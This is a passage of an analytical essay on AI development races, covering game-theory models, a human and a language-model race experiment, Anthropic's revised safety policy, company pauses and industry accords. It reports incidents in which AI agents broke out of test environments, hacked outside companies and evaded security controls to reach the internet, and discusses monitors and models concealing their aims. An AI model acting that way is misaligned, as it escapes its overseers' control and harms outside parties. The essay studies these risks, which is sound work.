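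In this version of the model, a hidden system also creates no danger until its developer deploys it. That is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was still testing them. If unreleased models are dangerous, a secret sprint exposes both developers to a risk that one of them does not know about.

The timing of news matters differently in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's paper of July 2026. In its model, each of two developers decides when to stop for good, and the danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. If each developer learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, each would want to stop if its rival had stopped, and knows that its rival would too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both continue until disaster,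 because whoever stops first loses ground for too long before the other reacts.

Faster news does not always help, however, when developers distrust each other. Take the paper's illustrative parameters, with a year as the unit of time, and suppose each developer sees only a 10 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes two years on average, there is an equilibrium in which willing developers stop at once. If it takes 15 months, that equilibrium disappears and the race always ends in disaster. If it takes nine months, stopping first is worthwhile again. In the middle case, news arrives soon enough that each developer prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but too late to make stopping first worthwhile, so neither stops. More transparency between distrustful rivals could therefore make things worse, at least within a narrow range. The example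 assumes a hazard of 1 a year, or a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing, so it shows that the effect is possible but reveals little about how common it is.

### Changing a developer's mind about the danger

As in Grace's example, a safety argument can change what developers do here without making them less selfish. A developer that estimates the hazard at 1 percent a year expects 14.3 years of profit from racing and 12.5 from joint pacing. If evidence persuades it that the hazard is 3 percent, racing is worth only 11.1, so joint pacing is now in its interest as well as what its conscience favors.

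One optimist can still keep the race going, because a developer that estimates the hazard at 1 percent will race whatever its rival does. A better-informed rival can then lower the danger by slowing down only if it is ahead, and only until the optimist catches up. This problem does not arise in the models because they assume that both developers know the true hazard. Altman's doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction suggests that developers are unlikely to agree on the number soon.

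*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the perceived harm is low, both race. As it rises, they can reach a point where each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and eventually one where each would pause anyway. But when one state is well ahead, there is also an intermediate range where the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, which gives the laggard a chance to overtake it by racing.

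Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters by scientists and polls of the public. One 2023 poll found 43 percent of respondents at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The letters and polls suggest what researchers and voters believe, but governments decide whether to pause, and Bessent was still ruling out a pause four months after the paper appeared.

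### An experiment with people

Experiments can partly test whether people hold back as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

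Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. But at the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

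Under these rules, occasional risks were tempting, but constant risk sharply lowered expected winnings. In the 90 percent group, two participants who always played safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always played unsafe could expect about 7. But in a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a participant could win the whole prize with a single unsafe move and only a 10 percent risk of losing it. That strategy was worth about 99 units.

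The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people whose maximum risk was 90 percent to play safe more often than those at 60 percent, but from the second round on, the two groups chose unsafe 56.4 and 55.8 percent of the time, respectively. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. After seeing how people behaved in these two groups, the researchers added a third with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than either of the others.

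The flat response between 60 and 90 percent risk casts some doubt on the idea that enough danger makes rivals careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of this race with three ranges of risk, much like the regions in Fudenberg and Koh's theorem. In a short race where unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, unsafe play prevails below a risk of 33 percent, and the players are collectively better off for it. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play still spreads. Above 78 percent, safe play wins without any regulation. The experiment had one group in each range, although its payoffs were somewhat different. Participants at 90 percent showed no sign of the predicted switch to safe play, even though a winner who played unsafe at the average rate had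 roughly an even chance of losing everything.

After their planned tests failed, the researchers ran an exploratory analysis of how participants responded to their rivals' choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. In the fullest statistical model, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a participant who had just played safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, a rival's unsafe choice raised the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 percent.

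The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In rounds after both players had chosen safe, participants took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind (coefficient of −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). This estimate loses statistical significance (−0.238, p = 0.113) if the model leaves out each person's first move. After a participant's own unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect changes sign, to about +0.17. A careful player who falls behind a careful rival may be tempted to catch up by taking risks, but the data do not support a general rule that players who are behind take more risks.

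### What a race for £2 says about companies

In this game, only a winner could suffer a setback, and it harmed no one else. The experiment therefore could not test whether people hold back because they fear a shared disaster, as the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's models do, or because they care about the public. It also could not isolate the effect of competition, because every participant had a rival and the rules of the contest never changed.

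The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of at most £5, and had two minutes for each choice. Someone who gambles with £1 for fun may still be careful with a company. Boards have months to decide, expert advice and a great deal to lose. They also answer to investors and staff, who could push them either way, and the experiment included neither group.

The game is more informative about how people react to one another. Participants seemed to pay more attention to a rival's last move than to whether their own maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. If executives are similar, one company's visible shortcut could spread to others. Visible restraint could spread too, since the same coefficient links a rival's safe move to more safe replies, and pacing without a regulator depends on that kind of response. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the link may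 not be causal, because each choice reflects the whole history of the race.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI language models played the same game against copies of themselves. The team included both earlier experimenters. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. People chose it 56 percent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

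The models also differed in how they responded to danger. Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always playing unsafe to almost never doing so. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted, playing unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time. Some of these models thus came closer than the human participants to the theory's prediction that players slow down when the danger is high enough.

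It is unclear how well the seven models in the main comparison understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension on a different, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each move, its unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the game was the same.

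A one-sentence instruction also greatly changed how the models played, even GPT-5-nano, which had hardly reacted to the danger. Pham and colleagues told the models how willing the executive they were playing was to take risks, using a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers treat this as obedience to a prompt and do not infer that the models have risk preferences of their own. The result is still relevant to Hendrycks's worry about companies that choose agents for their results. A company that wanted its agents to take more risks to keep up with a rival might be able to change their instructions instead of training new agents.

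## Company safety promises kept and dropped

A company that expects competition to make it less cautious can try to bind itself in advance. It publishes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises to take certain precautions before crossing it. The promise requires almost nothing of the company while its models are far below the threshold. When a model reaches it, the company has to pay for the precautions or rewrite the promise.

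Anthropic's choice depends partly on how long the precautions would delay it. Suppose that every three months of delay costs it $8 billion in revenue, as in the earlier estimate, and that breaking a promise would cost it $10 billion (an invented figure) through departing staff and lost trust. On financial grounds alone, Anthropic would keep a promise that delayed it by less than about four months and break one that delayed it for longer. A promise to stop for as long as the precautions take is especially hard to keep, because nobody can say in advance what it will cost.

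The company can also avoid the choice, because it writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can decide that a model falls just short of the threshold, or it can change the threshold.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the best-known company safety promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards were strong enough.

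In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that rivals would adopt similar policies. It had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, expecting governments to see the danger and help by the time models reached those levels.

The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote added in October 2024 covered the more ordinary case of another developer passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because the added risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

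In its first year under the policy, Anthropic found four cases in which it had not met the policy's exact terms. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and another could not establish the required sixfold safety margin. The company judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe. But the revised policy relaxed both requirements, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

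In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On May 14, it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 safeguards. Anthropic justified the security change by saying that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. This is plausible, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have reached the same view if no launch had been approaching.

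The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it considers reasonable. OpenAI adopted a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies later added similar filters. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This roughly matches the race to the top that Amodei describes, in a case where rivals could afford to copy the practice.

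### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, along with the duty to pause. Anthropic now lists the plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

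The two lists differ widely at the threshold where AI can automate research. Under the industry list, every developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states and the company's own chief executive, can use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list for that threshold includes ambitious research projects on security, records of all critical AI development and systematic tests of alignment, all of which it could complete and still be unable to show that its models are safe.

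The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on. Anthropic has a good record on these goals so far. It finished one, an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months before the deadline, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But Anthropic chose goals it thought achievable and does not treat them as hard commitments.

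Anthropic may still go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, one of the new rules requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had turned against regulation. Third, a company could not achieve some of the safeguards expected at higher levels on its own. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".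 Under the old policy, a pause until such security existed might have lasted for years.

### Did the pledge fail when it began to bind?

The timing supports critics who think so. A commitment does little to restrain a company if it lasts only until it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic kept its pledge while it could meet it with filters and better security, then rewrote it when a serious threshold was close. The company explained openly that it wanted to make the change before reaching the higher levels.

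Anthropic replies that if one company kept its pledge and paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's race model supports only part of this. In the model, a single developer that nearly stopped still lowered the total risk, at least as long as rivals did not absorb its customers and capital.

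The reply is also weak because Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the pledge because it expected reckless rivals, but it could have waited for one to appear, since the 2024 footnote already allowed it to respond. The feasibility argument for the rewrite is better, since a promise that nobody can fulfil was likely to fail later in a less orderly way.

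### What the frameworks allow if rivals are less careful

In place of the pledge, an appendix to Anthropic's policy ties its conduct to what competitors do. It covers three situations, all subject to the company's own judgment:

1. Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
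2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
3. A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. It has since added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves optional a pause that was once required.

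OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written competitors into their own frameworks a year earlier. The table compares the clauses.

| Framework | What normally applies | When the developer may do less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It keeps the required safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It keeps the required safeguards | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
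| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It treats the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry | Other developers do not adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It carries out its own plans | The industry-wide standard binds it only with a clear lead or with careful rivals |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before lowering a safeguard, the company must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, and its protections must remain stronger than the rival's. If every developer followed this last condition, two of them could not keep undercutting each other. But if one careless developer did not follow it, all the others could still lower their protections to just above that developer's level.

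The policies differ mainly in what happens when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, which is most of the time. Under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote, the safeguards stay in place until somebody shows that a rival lacks them. Under Anthropic's current appendix, the industry-wide standard does not bind when rivals' safeguards are uncertain. Google DeepMind's clause lets the company decide. The difference may matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals facing a moderate level of danger can sustain a slow pace only if each learns soon enough when the other speeds up.

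### Reaching a threshold in November

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in force, took effect on July 8. Its highest threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

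Anthropic rewrote this definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the company has not crossed the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the models that Anthropic had on July 15, a week after that change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at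 both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Meeting the threshold calls for the security projects, records and alignment tests on Anthropic's own list, and for outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, but it does not require Anthropic to pause. The appendix on competitors may also apply, because a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

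Outsiders cannot easily check how Anthropic applies the rule. METR had access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid revealing anything that could speed up other developers. Competition weakens the promise in a second way, by giving the company a respectable reason to hide measurements that would show whether it is keeping that promise.

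One finding made public was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR gathered its data between mid-August and late October, the same months Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

### The commitments made in Seoul

Other developers made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the thresholds at which risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds.

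By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, some of them late. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft at the deadline, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that year against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. They estimated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 percent, which means that much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting each other's practices.

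Publishing a safety framework is also easier than following one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document for it until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The dispute had no formal outcome because the commitments are voluntary and no body has the power to judge a breach.

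No signatory has publicly abandoned a model because it could not bring the risk below a threshold. This could mean that no model has been that dangerous, or that companies set thresholds they do not expect to reach. Anthropic signed the promise not to develop a model if it could not bring the risk below the threshold, but its current policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. The company now accepts that it might continue even when its models pose significant risks, if rivals' models do too.

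### Six cases of costly restraint

Companies have sometimes held back products even though it hurt them commercially, usually when no published threshold required it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic, which did not yet have a product, delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale, and gained a lead among consumers.

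In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. Its policy at the time had no threshold for hacking, so the company was not acting on an earlier promise. The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Any cost is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts, since its revenue grew by 144 percent in the quarter when it held Mythos back. The research group Epoch AI judged in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic also had some room to wait. OpenAI's public response was Altman's remark about fear-based marketing.

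OpenAI's pauses were shorter and followed incidents. In August 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked outside companies, it stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It lost training time but has not said how much. Some of the precautions outlasted the pause. According to OpenAI's November account, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed covers both pauses, so there is no sign that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest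 rival, slowed down with it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has lasted much longer. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the government began cutting it off. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic stood to lose a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A federal court in California ruled in August that one such designation was unlawful retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

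Within hours of the break in February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement excluded mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The episode resembles Williams's story of the chemist George, in which the job George refuses goes to somebody else, although OpenAI said it had set limits too. Anthropic also benefited, as its app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. Its overall revenue kept growing, so whatever it lost was small compared with its commercial sales.

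### The six-week delay

The latest case is the closest to the restraint that race models describe. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start the main training run for its next model until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. The company wanted the time to improve alignment and protect its model weights from theft. Anyone who copies the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, has the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well.

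Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

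In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

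Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of roughly $105 billion at the valuation of its share sale. The earlier estimate of what a delay would cost was based on the assumption that investors would value the company a fifth lower, but in this first test they valued it higher. A short delay evidently need not lower the share price, though the reason for the rise is unclear. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or valued better protection against theft. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

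Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not pace its work alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic did pace its work alone, but only for six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. It should become clearer in January whether OpenAI will delay any training in response.

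### When restraint has held

The table lists the six cases from shortest to longest, with two features that might explain how long restraint lasts.

| Case | Length | Followed an incident | Who would bear the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Yes | Outsiders and the company |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | Yes | Outsiders and the company |
| Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks, planned | No | Outsiders and the company |
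| Claude Mythos Preview | About 2 months | No | Mainly outsiders |
| The first Claude | About 6 months | No | Mainly outsiders |
| Pentagon terms | Over 9 months so far | No | Mainly outsiders |

Incidents seem to have prompted pauses but not made them last. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a visible failure, and they were the shortest of the six. A company may find it easy to stop after an accident and just as easy to resume once it has fixed the immediate cause. Restraint also did not last longer when the harm would have fallen on the company itself. Anthropic has held out longest over surveillance and weapons, which mainly threaten other people. These comparisons are only suggestive, because there are just six cases, all of them public because a company chose to announce them or could not hide them.

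A better explanation is how much each act of restraint threatened the company's competitive position. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but its research did not slow. Holding back Mythos reduced sales, but Anthropic could keep using the model internally. The pauses that did interrupt training lasted days or weeks. The exception is the delay of the first Claude, which lost Anthropic an early lead, but the company made that choice before ChatGPT's success had shown how much there was to gain.

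Anthropic's handling of its 2023 pledge fits this explanation. The company kept the parts that required filters and better security, and dropped the part that could have stopped its training indefinitely. Amodei still makes a version of that promise in his November essay, where he writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He gives no threshold for that belief and no test that an outsider could apply.

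## Agreements among developers and the rivals outside them

A company that fears careless rivals has less reason to drop its precautions if those rivals have agreed to take the same ones. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

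An agreement that gave them this confidence would need four things:

1. a limit that somebody can measure
2. a way to detect breaches
3. a response fast enough to take away what a breach gains
4. few capable rivals outside the agreement

Most efforts in 2026 have gone into detection. The Decoder noted in its report on the July letter from AI companies' employees that tools for coordinating an industry-wide slowdown do not exist yet.

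### From Amodei's essay to the December deadlines

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order. First, developers would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democracies would try to reach whatever verifiable agreements they could with authoritarian governments.

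Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call within hours. Altman had already said after OpenAI's security breach in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported. But endorsing the call did not yet commit any of their companies to a particular pace.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company: technical controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

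The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

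In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei turned from agreements to legislation. He asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Three days later, the accord's signatories agreed on dates with the White House. By December 31, each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

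| Step | Does it limit speed? | Can outsiders check it? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | It proposes limits for others to agree on | Evaluators can check Anthropic | Anthropic's reputation |
| The three endorsements | No | There is nothing specific to check | Little |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors can, but need not publish | Reputation; no penalty |
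| Paris Call | No | Partly, through testing "where appropriate" | Reputation; no set penalty |
| Amodei's November proposals | Yes, if a legislature adopts them | Yes, through evaluators and audits | Whatever the law provides |
| December deadlines | No | Yes, for the hiring and the dates | Reputation; no penalty |

### What the accord leaves free

The technical controls respond to the summer's failures. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet this standard and still double the speed of its research.

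Gan applied his race model to the accord and found that the accord would not slow the race. Each company would still decide how much compute to use for making models more capable, and would gain as much as before from finishing early. The auditors could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety research. The table shows the model's results when every developer must devote a given share of its compute to safety.

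| Compute for safety | Compute for capability research in a race | Catastrophe, developers race | Catastrophe, common pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Developers that race and spend 25 percent on safety run far more risk than developers that keep to a common pace and spend 5 percent. Gan adds that writing the accord's four layers into law would make them compulsory but would still let each company choose its own speed.

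The accord may achieve less than the table suggests, because it does not require any particular amount of safety research. It could also achieve more, since Gan does not model how well auditors do their work. If an unfavorable audit could stop the next training run, auditors would limit speed as well as check safety, and the verdict would need revising. For now, the accord sets no penalty for an unfavorable audit.

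### Finding something to measure

Gan's common rule limits the share of compute that goes into capability research. Inspectors could count a company's chips, but they would also have to decide how much of the chips' use was capability research. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may count as safety research and also make the model more useful. Every company would gain from calling its work safety research, so the limit's effectiveness would depend on how well the rule defined the two categories.

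A waiting period is easier to check because an inspector can compare two dates. Amodei wants a delay of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. If a company needs six months to build each generation, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle to about four months and cuts the pace by three quarters. The rule therefore becomes stricter as AI speeds up its own development, and that speedup is the danger Amodei wants the rule to address. However fast the work became, a company could complete only about four such cycles a year.

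The phrase "much stronger" is the weak point. A company could divide one large improvement into ten small ones, none of which triggers the wait. It could also keep using older AI systems to improve its models during the wait. A law would have to define how much improvement counts and over what period, and companies and inspectors would argue about the tests. Anthropic redefined its own threshold for automated research twice in four months, which suggests how hard such a definition is to write.

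Another kind of limit depends on what a model can do. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that Felstead describes as the most developed plan for a pause:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to contain it.
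5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

This scheme covers most of what Anthropic asked in June about any credible pause, namely "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It sets no length for the pause, so a company cannot know beforehand how much it will give up by signing. A company with weak models gives up little until it approaches the threshold, so it may join readily but find it hard to stay in once its models improve.

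### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants such evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to judge the training process as well as the finished model. He calls this the key to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

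They could verify things that an outsider has to take on trust, such as when a training run starts, how many chips it uses and whether researchers are already using a model that should be on hold. They could also have confirmed whether Anthropic moved more than 100 people into safety work, as it announced in November. An auditor who visits after a model is finished would have trouble reconstructing any of this.

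The evaluators would still miss other facts. A company might train a model on rented computers without telling its evaluators, though the bills would be hard to hide from anyone who could read its accounts. Evaluators who watch a training run may also be unable to tell whether the resulting model conceals its aims. And an evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI, so each party to an agreement would have to trust the evaluators at every other company, or all would have to admit the same organisation, which would then hold every competitor's secrets.

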